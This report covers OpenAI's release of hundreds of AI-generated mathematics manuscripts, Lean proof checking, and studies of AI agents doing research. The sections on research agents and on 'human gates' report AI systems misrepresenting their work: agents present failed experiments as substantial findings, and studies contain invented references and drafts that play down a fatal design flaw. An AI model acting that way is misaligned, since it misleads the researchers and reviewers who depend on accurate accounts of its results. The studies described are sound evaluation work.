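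A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair a proof. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

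The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this isn't an estimate of its error rate, because nobody had checked all the manuscripts or a random sample. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a computer-checked proof. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had one.

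### What Lean checks

The computer-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that does the job Coq did for the four-colour theorem. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks each step. A sign error like those that invalidated three manuscripts would normally make the proof fail this check.

Specialists used to write proofs in this form slowly, but AI can now do much of the work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the files for those proofs record a running time of one week. The share of the 722 manuscripts that have computer-checked proofs may therefore rise quickly.

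People still have to check two things after Lean accepts a proof. The first is whether the author has added assumptions, since a logically valid proof can rest on a false one. This is usually quick because Lean can list the assumptions. The second, which is harder, is whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, as with Coq.

For a public leaderboard of difficult problems on Lean's website, people review each new problem before it is added, and a program verifies the solutions.

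### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The twin prime conjecture is a famous unsolved problem. It holds that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One way to state it is that, however large a number N you choose, there is such a pair above it:

**for every N, there are primes p > q > N with p − q ≤ 2**

Suppose that an author instead writes:

**for every N, there are different primes p and q, both above N, with p − q ≤ 2**

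A reader may not notice the change, because "p − q" looks like the distance between the two primes. But the second version doesn't require p to be the larger one. If N is 100, then p = 101 and q = 211 satisfy it, since 101 − 211 is −110, which is less than 2. (For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean defines the result as 0, which is also less than 2.)

The second statement is easy to prove. Mathematicians have known since antiquity that there are infinitely many primes, so there are always two above N. The smaller one can serve as p, which completes the proof. Lean would verify it, and the author could announce a computer-checked proof of the twin prime conjecture without having proved anything about twin primes.

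An expert would spot this mistake in a minute. Research-level statements are harder to check because they can depend on pages of definitions, any of which could contain a similar slip. Still, checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, and a longer proof doesn't make the statement harder to check.

Suppose that each of OpenAI's 372 groups has one main result, and that an expert needs 40 hours to check an ordinary proof and 4 hours to check a formal statement. Checking all the results would take 14,880 hours without Lean and 1,488 hours with Lean proofs for every result. With Lean proofs for 42% of the results, it would take about 9,260 hours, almost all on the other 58%. These times are invented, but they show why computer-checked proofs could save a great deal of expert work and why covering less than half of the results saves much less.

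The Navier–Stokes result came with a written paper and a Lean proof, and a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be correct, but mathematicians who study the paper aren't studying the proof that Lean verified.

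### What verified proofs leave to mathematicians

A correct proof can also prove something mathematicians already knew. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website's owner, Thomas Bloom, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. The output was useful as a literature search, but people misinterpreted it as new mathematics.

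Mathematicians then have to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

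Some of the manuscripts were also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Better models may fix this. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile already found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other researchers better than before.

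The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an independent panel formed by nine prominent researchers after OpenAI approached some of them for advice. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) points out that mathematicians have traditionally expected a paper's authors to understand its argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. With AI, someone can publish a proof without doing any of these things.

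This shifts work from authors to readers. A person who spends two years on a proof has done the hardest part of interpreting it before anyone else sees it, and can then explain it in lectures and answer questions. No one had done this for the 722 manuscripts when they were released. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results, which would cover part of the cost of interpreting them. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that AGMAI called the release the beginning of human understanding of this work, not its completion.

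However, nobody is obliged to read the manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the release outright, stating that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work and urging them to stop collaborating with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). If the field ignored most of the results, they would add little to its workload. But researchers working on one of the same problems can hardly ignore a claimed solution, because they need to know whether to continue. People who are excited about the results may not regard reading them as a burden. Michael Douglas, of Harvard University, said that the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

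The disagreement continued after OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October. It published two but withheld a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which underlie much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times describes mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting three days after the announcement as both excited by AI's progress and critical of the labs' secrecy.

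### Research papers by agents

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. Machine learning papers, for example, go to a few expert reviewers, whose verdicts vary a lot. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good, especially if the AI's developers submitted many papers and reported only the accepted ones.

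Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personality traits of language models and the other about detecting when the data a model receives have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

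The agents did all the engineering, though nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as substantial findings. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

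The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, they mixed the fatal objections with many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The experts' main contribution was to recognise which problems were fatal. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recommended accepting a good one.

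The papers also took a long time to interpret. The first versions were so hard to follow that the researchers asked for a rewrite, which one reviewer still found so "dense and heavily hedged" that it obscured what the agent had done. Grading took the experts days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. The reviewers found a few minor results interesting, but they had to read through the rest to find them.

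The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. A second test, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, produced similar failures. The study is good evidence that skill at running experiments doesn't guarantee good judgement about what they show, but it gives little indication of how long that gap will last. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

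### Human checkpoints in social science

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a few human decisions could make AI-written research more reliable. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce studies from four large collections of health and population data. In one version, the model worked from start to finish without human decisions. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the study design and the final paper. The researchers call these approvals "gates".

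Three experts judged the results and found critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that the data didn't support, in 72 of 100 studies without the restrictions and 16 of 100 with them. The difference was largest for records from China's Qing dynasty, a subject the model had probably seen little about in training.

The headline comparison changes two things at once, so it can't show how much the people contributed. A smaller experiment separated them, with 20 studies in each combination:

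| Share of studies with a critical failure | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code handles the data | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 studies failed with human gates and 21 of 40 without them. Human gates plausibly reduce failures, but chance could explain a difference of this size. Fixed programs made a larger difference, as 11 of 40 studies failed with them and 23 of 40 without them. Much of the improvement that the paper's title credits to human attention therefore seems to come from ordinary software.

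The 16% figure also understates the problems that remained. Even with the restrictions, experts judged that 35% of the studies had designs that couldn't support a claim about cause and effect. In one study, the AI examined whether a rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. The people it compared were already on different paths before the scheme began, so the design couldn't isolate the scheme's effect. A fixed program detected this, but the AI's early drafts played it down, and a person finally refused to approve the study.

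Zhu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how people should divide their attention between a gate and general oversight of the project. The best share for the gate is

**share = (1/a) × ln(c × n × a / g)**

Here *a* measures how productive attention is at the gate, *g* measures how productive it is in general oversight, *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates for that step, and *c* measures how tightly their quality clusters. With *a* = 2 and *c* = *g* = 1, the share is 35% for one candidate and 90% for three. If *c* × *n* × *a* is no larger than *g*, having no gate is best.

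In this model, the share of human attention needed at the gate rises with the number of candidates the AI generates but doesn't depend on their typical quality. Quality cancels out because the researchers assumed that it multiplies the value of everything else. The model also fixes the total amount of human attention in advance, so it can't show whether people would need to spend more or fewer hours.

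The experiment doesn't settle that either, because the researchers didn't record how long people spent on the three approvals in each study or whether different people would have made the same decisions. The approvals could have taken a few minutes or several days.
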